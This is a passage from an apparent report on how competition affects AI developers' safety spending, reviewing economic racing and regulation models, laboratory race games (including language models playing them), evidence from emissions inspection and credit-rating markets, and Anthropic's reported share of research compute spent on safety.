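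In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The risk is equivalent to a constant disaster rate of 0.9, which is between the cutoffs, so either outcome is possible. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. If the firms paced together from an equal start, each would earn 16% more than in a race, according to the paper's formulas. So the firms could remain in a race that both would like to end, because neither trusts the other to stop.

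Faster safety research makes restraint easier, since firms give up less growth by keeping to its pace. Patience helps too, because the greatest dangers of a race come later. But a risk that is low compared with the profits at stake leads firms to race. Firms count only their own losses, so a risk they accept might be unacceptable to everyone else.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. A developer may have a much more capable system internally than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the risk is between the cutoffs, pacing fails if rivals cannot see a new system soon enough, because a firm can build a large lead before anyone reacts. They conclude that transparency about internal capabilities is important.

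That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowledge of rivals increased the danger. The results differ because the teams in that model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and react, and expecting that reaction discourages them from speeding up in the first place. Frontier developers release products repeatedly and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits them better, at least until one gains a lead that the others cannot close.

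### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

The table compares the five main models.

| Model | What competition does to safety | What weakens or reverses the effect | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More teams take fewer precautions | Teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking | Fewer teams, less enmity, joint projects |
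| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More firms shift a fixed pool of resources toward speed | Few firms with ample resources spend more on safety | Consolidation, credible commitments, a cautious public project |
| Choi and colleagues | Firms release early to win market share | Weak tests and similar products lead firms to wait for a rival's release | Liability, smaller first-mover advantages, regulation of releases |
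| Gan | More developers increase the pressure on each to speed up | Each developer adds a fixed amount of risk, or all publish their findings at once | A common limit on research |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms race when the risk is low | A high risk makes it profitable to slow down | Faster safety research, transparency about internal systems |

Some of the economic models' assumptions match how AI developers operate. Gan and Bueno de Mesquita et al. assume that safety research and model development compete for the same resources, and Anthropic has acknowledged that they do. Choi et al. assume that developers can withdraw a product, as Anthropic did with Fable. This holds except for open-weight models.

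Other assumptions are less realistic. The models mostly treat developers as identical, although a delay would hurt Anthropic more than SpaceXAI, whose parent company has other income. They also tend to treat safety and capability as separate. If Anthropic is right that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, some of the research that Gan counts as racing would also produce safety knowledge, and slowing down would help less.

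Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most: the probability of catastrophe, how much rivals would slow down if one developer held back, and the size of the first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large advantage. Early products collect data that improves later ones, AI helps its developer build the next system, and customers find it hard to leave a supplier that knows their habits.

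Business purchases suggest that leading has brought a smaller advantage so far, since companies can switch developers cheaply and Anthropic kept growing even in a quarter when its models reportedly compared poorly with OpenAI's. But this evidence concerns ordinary sales, while in most of the economic models developers compete to lead in a far more powerful technology. If AI begins to do most of the research on its successors, a short lead could become permanent.

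Enterprise demand affects the race in these models mainly through the prize. When Gan lowers the prize from 50% of the industry's value to 25% and leaves κ unchanged, three developers cut their research from 50% of computing power to about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Raising the prize to 75% raises research to its 95% limit and the probability of catastrophe to 81%. Growing demand would therefore intensify the race if most of the new business went to the leading developer. If customers divided their spending among several developers, the same growth would give each more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from winning the race.

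## Economic models of customers who pay for safety

Unlike the racing models, some economic models treat safety as part of the product, so a developer can recover some of its spending on precautions by charging more.

### When a safety measure pays for itself

Suppose a measure costs a developer $100 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion harm by one percentage point. The expected benefit to the world is $500 million, five times the cost. But the developer considers only its own gain:

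developer's gain = share of the harm it bears × $500 million + extra payments from customers

The developer buys the safety measure when it gains more than $100 million from doing so. If it bears 10% of the harm, it gains $50 million and does not buy the measure. If customers would also pay $60 million more for the safer model, it gains $110 million and buys the measure. The table shows the developer's gain, in millions of dollars, for other combinations of its share of the harm and the extra amount customers would pay.

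| Share of the harm the developer bears | Customers pay nothing extra | Customers pay $30 million | Customers pay $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 10% | 50 | 80 | 110 |
| 15% | 75 | 105 | 135 |
| 20% | 100 | 130 | 160 |

Each percentage point of the harm that the developer is liable for adds as much to its incentive to buy the safety measure as $5 million from customers. Above 20%, the developer buys the measure even if customers pay nothing for it. But a small developer with $5 billion in assets and insurance cannot pay for more than 10% of the harm, whatever a court orders, so its decision depends more on its customers.

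The extra payments also depend on bargaining. If the measure is worth $60 million to customers but they negotiate the price increase down to $30 million, a developer that bears 10% of the harm gains only $80 million and does not adopt the measure.

### One developer and its competing customers

Tsoy models this bargaining. One developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. They make their decisions in order:

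1. The developer chooses how much safety training to give the AI model.
2. Each firm negotiates its fee with the developer.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and demand sets their prices.

Accidents raise a firm's costs:

cost per unit of output = a + b / S^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is how expensive accidents are, and β is how quickly training reduces them. S is the total amount of safety training, including both the firm's own data and the developer's. The developer's data is less useful because it is less specific to the firm's business.

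Suppose five firms sell fairly similar products, and accidents reduce each firm's profit by $100 million divided by S, the number of units of training it buys. If each unit costs $1 million, each firm does best by buying 10 units. It then spends $10 million on training and loses another $10 million to accidents.

Competition takes firms to 10, more than the level of about 6.5 that would maximise the industry's profit. When accidents raise one firm's costs, some of its customers go to its rivals. If the products are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that rivals gain 57% of the sales the firm loses. Each competing firm wants to win those sales, but firms maximising their joint profit would ignore them because they only move between firms.

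The extra safety is excessive only from the industry's point of view. Consumers also benefit from lower costs, and counting their gain raises the best level of safety to about 10.4. That figure still excludes the direct harm that accidents do to consumers and everyone else.

More competitors do not necessarily mean safer products, because adding competitors leaves each firm with fewer sales and less profit to protect. With two firms in the same market instead of five, each would choose about 12.

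The developer's training helps every customer at once, but the developer pays for it before negotiating fees and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the developer's data costs half as much per unit as the firms' own, and n units of it are worth as much to each firm as √n units of the firm's own data. The industry would earn most if the developer bought 25 units, worth 5 to each firm. If the developer can collect only half of each firm's gain in fees, it buys about 6 units, worth 2.5. The firms would be better off paying for more together, but they negotiate separately.

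Charging by the token, as Anthropic mostly does, lowers the developer's contribution to about 2.1. A per-token fee raises a customer firm's production costs and reduces its sales, so the developer can collect less of the benefit than it could through a fixed fee.

In this example, the developer's low spending makes safety more expensive but does not make the products less safe, because the firms add enough training to reach 10 anyway. Low spending would reduce safety if the developer had so many customers that its own training took them past the level they would choose for themselves. It would probably also reduce protection against weapons misuse, which Tsoy does not model, because a travel agency has little reason to add whatever the developer leaves out.

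Tsoy also argues that competition between developers would lower their fees without changing how much they invest in safety. This result requires that customers find switching costly, because otherwise developers would cut prices until they earned nothing from serving customers. Ramp's economist called the cost of switching minimal, so the result may not hold for the current market.

### What regulation does to safety and profit

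Tsoy compares several ways for a government to intervene, assuming that it can enforce them perfectly.

| Intervention | Effect on safety | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for firms' finished products | None if firms already meet it, otherwise positive | Can be positive or negative, and a very strict standard may stop firms using AI |
| Minimum standard for the developer's model | The developer does more and the firms may do less, but the total does not fall | A moderate standard can raise industry profit, while a very strict one may drive the developer out |
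| Higher fines for accidents | Positive if training can prevent most accidents | Negative |
| Subsidies for safety training | Positive if they go to firms that add training, or to the developer if firms add none | Positive, at public expense |
| Moving existing liability from firms to the developer | None | None, because the developer raises its fees to cover it |

In the example with five firms, a rule requiring the developer to buy 25 units of training would save the industry about $3 million. The products would be no safer, because each firm would buy 2.5 fewer units of its own. A regulator that wanted safer products would have to set a standard above 10 for the finished product, or make accidents more expensive.

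A weak standard can even reduce safety, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In the paper's model, a developer and a specialist firm share the revenue from a product. If each receives 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and each has a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds, then without regulation each adds 0.5, for a total of 1.

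Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.9. The developer can choose to add nothing, because the specialist must then supply the full 0.9 or leave the market. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, the specialist's falls from 0.75 to 0.09, and the product becomes less safe. Laufer and colleagues found that suitable standards for both companies could instead improve safety and leave both better off.

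Tsoy does not find that weak rules backfire. The two models differ in how the firm responds when the developer does less. Tsoy's firms make up the difference even without a rule, as long as they are adding training of their own, while the specialist in the other model adds a fixed amount unless a rule requires more. A government that regulates only the businesses using AI therefore needs to know whether they would replace a safeguard that the developer removed.

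### Reputation and less careful competitors

Large developers may also invest in safety because an accident would damage their reputation. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows how this investment can help a less careful competitor. An established company has to train its model partly for safety, which makes it somewhat less useful. A new company attracts less attention from the public and regulators, so it can train more for performance.

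More data then cannot raise the established company's performance past a certain limit, and a newcomer can match that performance with a finite amount of data. In the middle range of the results, with a value estimated from real language models, if the established company increases its data 16-fold, a newcomer must increase its own only about eightfold to keep up. Beyond that range, the newcomer needs hardly any more data.

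The newcomer has less of an advantage if it faces similar safety demands, or if safety training reduces performance less. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that entry by less careful companies can lead to a race to the bottom. Closer scrutiny of the largest developers therefore makes the market more competitive but may send customers to models with weaker safeguards.

The model assumes that every customer chooses the best-performing product, so it leaves out buyers who would pay the established company for its extra safety. It also represents AI training with a simple statistical method and does not cover whether the newcomer survives.

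### Taking computing power from customers

Developers can also free up computing power for safety by giving customers less service. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The calculation uses much the same scenario of rapid progress as Gan's racing model, but has only one developer, which follows a regulator's orders. At first, capability research receives 50% of the developer's computing power, customers 45% and safety 5%.

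Raising safety's share to 14.8% by giving customers less would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Customers would lose 11.5% of the value of the service they would otherwise receive during the period. Doing more of the safety work early would lower the probability to 51% with the same loss to customers, because early findings reduce all later risk.

Taking the computing power from research also hurts customers, because it delays better models and the day when research no longer needs its chips. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all computing power after that day, they lose less by giving up some service now instead. Below that share, some of the computing power should come from research too.

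Research should also contribute if it already uses more than about 64% of computing power. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its research may use that much. Gan calculates that at least 73% of the company's computing expenses in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

The 63.5% threshold also depends on how quickly additional AI services lose value for customers. Under one alternative assumption it falls to 36.5%, and under another it exceeds 100%, in which case research should contribute whatever customers could use. Gan therefore provides a way to compare the two sources rather than a firm recommendation. Because the developer in this model has no profit motive, the results do not show that customers would accept worse service or that a developer would risk losing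 them to a rival.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

Customers will pay more for safety only if they believe they are getting it. In the earlier example of the $100 million measure, the developer bears 10% of the harm and customers are willing to pay $60 million. If customers cannot check whether the developer has taken the measure, it can collect the $60 million either way. The measure would cost the developer $100 million and save it only $50 million in liability, so it would do better to only pretend to take the measure. Customers who understand this will not pay the extra.

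Economic research described in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that the less buyers can tell about a product's safety, the further producers' care tends to fall below the level that is best for society. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies also have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace.

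Buyers can inspect some forms of safety themselves. A bank, for example, can check which files an AI agent is allowed to open and can read a log of its actions. But the bank needs evidence from someone else to learn whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon.

Buyers can learn about a developer's safety most directly from an audit, in which an independent expert examines the developer's tests and safeguards. But they have to trust the auditor, who may hesitate to offend the developer paying for the audit. *Both eyes open* (2023) models private regulators that monitor AI companies. In this model, paying regulators for each violation they catch works worse than rewarding them for deterring unsafe behaviour. One likely reason is that a regulator paid per violation earns nothing when companies behave well.

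Certification reduces an audit to a pass or fail, which a purchasing department can use without technical knowledge, but it gives developers no reason to exceed the standard. In surveys, business buyers say they ask suppliers for SOC 2 reports on data protection, which serve a similar purpose. This demand shows that an outside assessment can influence a purchase, although not that it makes suppliers safer.

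A warranty can persuade buyers that a model is safe without an inspection, because it costs a careful developer less to offer than a careless one. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of leaking a customer's data and a careless one has a 5% chance. A promise to pay $100 million after a leak costs the careful developer an average of $1 million a year and the careless one $5 million. If the customer will pay $3 million more a year for a model with the warranty, only the careful developer profits from offering it. But a warranty normally compensates only the customer, so buyers can infer little from it about the danger to anyone else. It is also worthless for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer.

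Insurance can cover harm to outsiders, but it encourages safety only if the insurer can judge the risk. Suppose the developer in the first example insures its 10% share of the $50 billion harm. The $100 million measure would lower the insurer's expected payments by $50 million, and the insurer could pass this saving on through a lower premium. If the insurer cannot verify the measure, it charges the same premium either way. The developer then has even less reason to take the measure than it would without insurance, because the insurer pays the developer's share of the harm. Insurers also have little experience to draw on when pricing a rare catastrophe.

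There is little direct evidence that any of these arrangements has made frontier AI safer. Liability gives companies a reason to buy insurance and accept audits, but research on it is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies in which greater liability had little or no effect on product safety, and others in which competition made products less safe. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence of how well these measures work in the long term.

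## Laboratory games and evidence from other industries

Economic models assume that developers cut safety when they benefit from it. Researchers can test parts of that assumption outside AI companies by paying people to play a racing game, or by studying industries where competition increased and records of safety or honesty exist.

### A race between two players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and 340 finished. Each player ran an imaginary company in a technological race against one other player. In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players didn't know when the race would end. Games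 averaged 9.6 rounds.

A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Players also earned points in each round:

| Player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Unsafe play therefore earned 1.4 more points than safe play whatever the rival did, and also gained half a step. The player who had gone furthest at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied split the prize.

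The only cost of unsafe play came after the last round. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose every point from the race, with a probability that depended on how often that player had chosen unsafe development:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafe

Only the winner of the race risked losing everything. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

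Risk builds up over the whole game, so the best choice for a single round can be a poor plan for the race. The table shows the points a player can expect if each player keeps to one choice for nine rounds, the average length of a game under the rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
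| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 60%, two safe players each earn more than twice as much as two unsafe ones. A player does best by staying safe if the rival is always safe, but against a rival who is always unsafe, playing unsafe too earns 27.2 points and staying safe earns 5.4. A player who is safe whatever happens is also easy to exploit, because a rival who plays unsafe once in nine rounds and safe in the rest finishes half a step ahead, with less than a 7% chance of a setback.

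### What the players did

After the first round, players chose unsafe development in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the two higher risks and found practically no difference. Players' willingness to gamble, measured before the race, did not predict unsafe play either.

The difference between the 10% group and the higher-risk groups was no longer statistically significant once Fernández Domingos and Han adjusted for nationality and other characteristics. They had added the 10% group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

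The rival's last move mattered more. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 70%. The estimate is based on 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

It probably overstates how strongly players reacted to each other, because some pairs may have contained two reckless people. In an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, a rival's unsafe move raised a player's odds of switching from safe to unsafe play by only about a third, and even that increase could plausibly be due to chance.

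The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, a player one step further behind had about 34% higher odds of turning unsafe, equivalent to a 57% chance rather than 50%. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses before collecting the data, and they caution against interpreting the results as causal.

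Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself reduced safety. Measuring that would require a comparison group of players who sought the same prize without a rival. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. If it had also hurt bystanders, players might have been more careful out of concern for them, or they might have acted the same.

The experiment gives some support to the idea, central to Fudenberg and Koh's model, that competitors respond to each other's conduct. However, the players saw each rival's choice after every round, while an AI developer often cannot tell how thoroughly another has tested a model.

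### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

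The models behind these averages behaved quite differently from one another. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 12% to 15% of decisions at every level of risk. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it was almost no help in predicting what GPT-5-nano did.

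Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano's share of unsafe choices was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. Armstrong and colleagues' basic model predicts that safety declines steadily as teams join a race, and neither GPT model showed that pattern. But the points for each choice changed with the number of players, and the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, so the result is weak evidence against the theory.

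Changing the one sentence in the prompt that described the company's executive had a much larger effect. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 17% of those about expected payoffs. The more capable models may have understood the game much better. Even so, their choices are evidence of how models respond to a prompt, and offer little evidence of how an AI company's executives would behave.

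### Vehicle tests and customers who want leniency

Studies of real markets can measure the effect of competition, which the game could not, because some companies have more competitors than others. Vehicle emissions tests are a useful case because the customer would often prefer a more lenient test. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while its exhaust is breathed mostly by strangers.

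New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to carry out vehicle emissions tests and fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Facilities could not compete on price, but they could attract drivers by passing cars that should have failed, for instance by erasing the faults stored in a car's computer before the test. Failing a car risked losing a regular customer, who might spend over $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

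The researchers counted the competitors within 0.2 miles of each facility and compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's age, mileage, make and model, and for the area and year. One more competitor raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. On average 93% of cars passed, so the increase amounts to roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

Customer pressure is the most likely reason that testing facilities became more lenient when competitors were nearby. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's fleet, did not become more lenient. Competition also made little difference to the test results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch facilities. Competition increased leniency more at new facilities than at established ones, because new facilities had few regular customers and could not offer an introductory price.

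The effect in New York is tiny, perhaps because the market was already crowded. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where about half of the more than 50 local markets had a single car inspection company. The government decides how many companies may operate in each market, and it let more into 13 of them. The paper follows the same cars and companies before and after these changes, using over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old.

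When a competitor arrived, the chance that a car would pass its whole inspection at an existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose about five points from 90%, so companies rejected only half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates started rising at least six months before the competitor opened, probably because companies wanted a reputation for easy tests by the time drivers had a choice.

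The first competitor accounted for most of the increase in false passes. Further ones added less, and Barahona and colleagues found some signs that a large number might reduce false passes. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they found almost no effect. A study of a crowded market can therefore make competition look harmless, because most of the harm came with earlier competitors.

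If AI follows the same pattern, reducing the number of frontier developers from five to four would do little for safety. Gan's model implies otherwise, since it predicts a large difference between two developers and four. The Chilean evidence does not settle the disagreement because, although it comes from real companies, they provide a standard service at a fixed maximum price and are not racing to invent anything.

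The Chilean companies would have been better off as a group if all had stayed honest, because leniency put their licences at risk and did not enlarge the pool of drivers they shared. But each company could attract drivers by being more lenient than the others. This race to the bottom began even in markets with only two companies, where it should have been easiest to agree to stay strict.

Air pollution rose by about 20% at monitoring stations in the affected markets. Road accidents did not measurably increase, although companies had also become more lenient about brakes and other safety equipment. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers who learned of a fault repaired it later or drove more carefully until they did. Drivers had a much stronger reason to fix their brakes than their exhausts. Similarly, a business might repair a weakness that exposes its own data even if its AI supplier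 overlooked it, but would have less reason to add a missing safeguard against weapons misuse.

The researchers recommend giving each area to a single inspection company, chosen by auction, so that companies compete for the contract rather than for individual drivers. They also propose assigning drivers to a company and charging them for switching. For AI, this lesson applies more to auditors than to developers. A government could remove an auditor's reason to please the developer by assigning auditors to developers.

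Manufacturers may respond to competition much as inspectors do. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers prompted by the discovery that Volkswagen had installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead, and found more cheating where competition was stronger.

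### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The company that issues a bond pays for the rating and wants a high one because it lowers borrowing costs. Investors want an accurate rating but don't pay for it.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business until Fitch expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses that difference to compare what happened to the older agencies' ratings.

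Where Fitch gained more market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted bond yields, the returns investors demand for holding a bond, less well. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer investments when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

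Measures from companies' accounts predicted default no worse when competition was high. This is evidence against another explanation for the pattern, that the agencies were as honest as before but Fitch grew fastest in industries where default was hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn also repeated the analysis using only the growth they could have forecast from Fitch's 1995 market share, which later events in an industry could not have influenced. Their interpretation is still open to challenge, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the episode and tests the opposite view, that agencies do not sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

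One explanation for the decline is that competition weakens the reward for a good reputation. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a lot to lose if investors stop trusting it. If a competitor will take some of those profits anyway, the agency has less to lose by giving generous ratings now. Investors are also slow to notice inflated ratings, because defaults are rare and may come years later. The same could be true of an AI developer whose customers can easily leave. Competition gives it a reason to please them now and reduces the future profits that an accident would put at risk.

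Competition does not always lead to higher credit ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of governments' debt from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. DBRS appeared to be relatively lenient, so the older agencies evidently did not copy it. Lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate. The study also found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

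### When competition saved lives

Competition can improve safety when the customer is the person at risk. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper studied a 2006 reform that encouraged English hospitals to compete for patients. After the reform, death rates fell more in places where patients had several hospitals to choose from than in places where they had few, and treatment cost no more.

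The English hospitals and the New York garages worked for fixed prices, so they had to attract people with the quality of their service. Competition pushed each to provide what people wanted from it, which was survival for hospital patients and a pass for drivers.

The contrast supports the view that competition among AI developers helps buyers more than it helps third parties. But the hospital results do not show that competition will always improve safety for buyers, because patients can recognise some signs of poor care more easily than companies can recognise weaknesses in a model.

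### Safety when money is short

Competition can also affect safety indirectly, by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly if they were small. Financial condition seemed to matter even though passengers care about crashes and regulators set safety rules for every airline. The finding concerns profit, not the number of competitors, so it supports only part of the argument that competition makes flying more dangerous.

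In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found a similar pattern among companies' own workers. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt, rose when a company's cash flow fell, and declined when it received extra cash. More injuries were also associated with lower company value, which makes it less likely that managers had simply found a profitable way to economise. Some may have known that safety spending was worthwhile but been unable to raise the money.

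### How AI developers differ

AI customers have less reason to want weak safeguards than drivers have to want lenient emissions tests. A driver with a polluting car benefits directly from a false pass, while an ordinary business gains nothing if a model will help someone make a weapon. The business may still object to a safeguard's side effects, as Anthropic's customers did over Fable's refusals and data storage. A developer can reduce these objections with more accurate filters or better privacy protection, but a garage can satisfy the driver only by passing the car.

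Harm from AI also varies much more in how visible it is. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will probably notice, and the developer's reputation will suffer. A developer that skips a test for dangerous biological knowledge may see no consequences for years, which makes its position more like a rating agency's than an airline's. But investors can check a rating agency's work against a regular supply of defaults, while nobody can wait for a series of AI catastrophes to find out which developer was careful.

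The worst outcomes also differ in scale. The studies of real markets concern harms that are individually small or moderate and that a company can usually survive. An AI catastrophe could destroy the developer responsible. This gives developers a reason for caution that a garage lacks, although the racing models show that reason may not be enough.

A legal minimum could stop competition from pushing safety below a certain level, but only if somebody checks compliance properly. New York revoked the licences of 66 vehicle inspection facilities in 2010 and suspended those of another 109, but competition still led to leniency. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emissions limits. Immediately after the change, more than half of the vehicles that the new limits should have put at risk of failing passed. The number of results also dropped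 sharply at the legal limit, another sign that inspectors had adjusted them.

Those inspectors measured exhaust gases against an exact limit. Evaluators of AI models have no comparably simple way to measure the risk of misuse or loss of control, and developers run many of the tests themselves. A weak minimum standard for AI could therefore be even easier to meet on paper. The White House accord provides for outside audits, but it is voluntary.

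The evidence on shortage of money applies to some AI developers more than others. Anthropic has large cash reserves, unlike a struggling airline or a factory that cannot afford repairs. OpenAI relies on investors to cover its losses, which makes it more like the companies in those studies, though its investors have so far provided enormous sums. Smaller developers may be in a worse financial position than either.

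Even a rich developer can be short of computing power, as Anthropic has been, and data centres take time to build. A safety team may then have the money for an experiment but not the chips. If safety work suffers when the resources it needs are scarce, as the studies of airlines and workplaces suggest, developers could cut back on it during a boom in demand, when their revenue is growing fastest.

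## How much developers spend on safety

If developers neglect safety when chips are scarce, their spending should show it, but few publish the figures needed to check. Anthropic did not give investors a safety budget, and Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published the share of their computing power that goes to safety. The traceable figures come almost entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most are percentages of computing power, each measured against a different total.

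### One week of research at Anthropic

The most informative figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reports that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what the company counted as safety. Interpretability research studies how a model works internally, and evaluations test it for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

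Anthropic gave a second figure of about 12%, which journalists have described in conflicting ways. Infobae and a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, describe it as safety's share of the research computing power that AI agents directed. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says AI-driven research of every kind made up 12% of the total. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", a different activity from research. Business Today and Mint support the first description, which is very probably right. Both figures describe the same week, so they do not show that safety's share fell from 12% to 6%.

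On that reading, less than 6% of the research computing power that agents did not direct must have gone to safety. If agents directed a quarter of the total, for example, their safety work would make up 3% of the total, and only 4% of the remaining three-quarters would have gone to safety. Training a frontier model uses enormous computing power, and safety research usually needs less, as Infobae notes, so the difference doesn't mean that agents care more about safety than Anthropic's staff do.

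The 6% also excludes the chips that serve customers. Tom's Hardware's estimate for the first half of 2026 implies that about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing bill went to training, research and internal use. If the split was similar in the July week, safety research used about 4% of the company's total computing power, close to the 5% that Gan assumes in his model of racing developers.

A rough amount in dollars follows from the same assumption. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the July week was typical of the quarter, safety research used about $400 million of it:

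$10 billion × 66% × 6% = $396 million

That is a large research budget by most standards, but price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic more in the same quarter, about $600 million in revenue.

However, a single week may not be typical. If Anthropic had started a large training run on 14 July, safety's share would have dropped even if no safety project had lost any chips. Anthropic also chose the week and did the sorting itself. It plans to publish new figures regularly and to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such figures.

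### What counts as safety research

Anthropic calls its estimates conservative. According to The Business Times, when computing power advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. Business Today adds that some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on chips, so safety's share of computing power understates the amount of safety work.

How a developer counts work that serves both safety and capability can greatly change the share it reports as safety. Suppose it uses 4% of its research computing power on pure safety, 10% on work that serves both purposes equally and 86% on pure capability. It could honestly report 4% under Anthropic's rule, or 14% if it counts the shared work as safety.

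Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an even stricter rule. They want developers to publish how they divide their computing power, so that outsiders can check whether developers have slowed down, and they would count anything that improves capability as capability work, however much it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather misclassify some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

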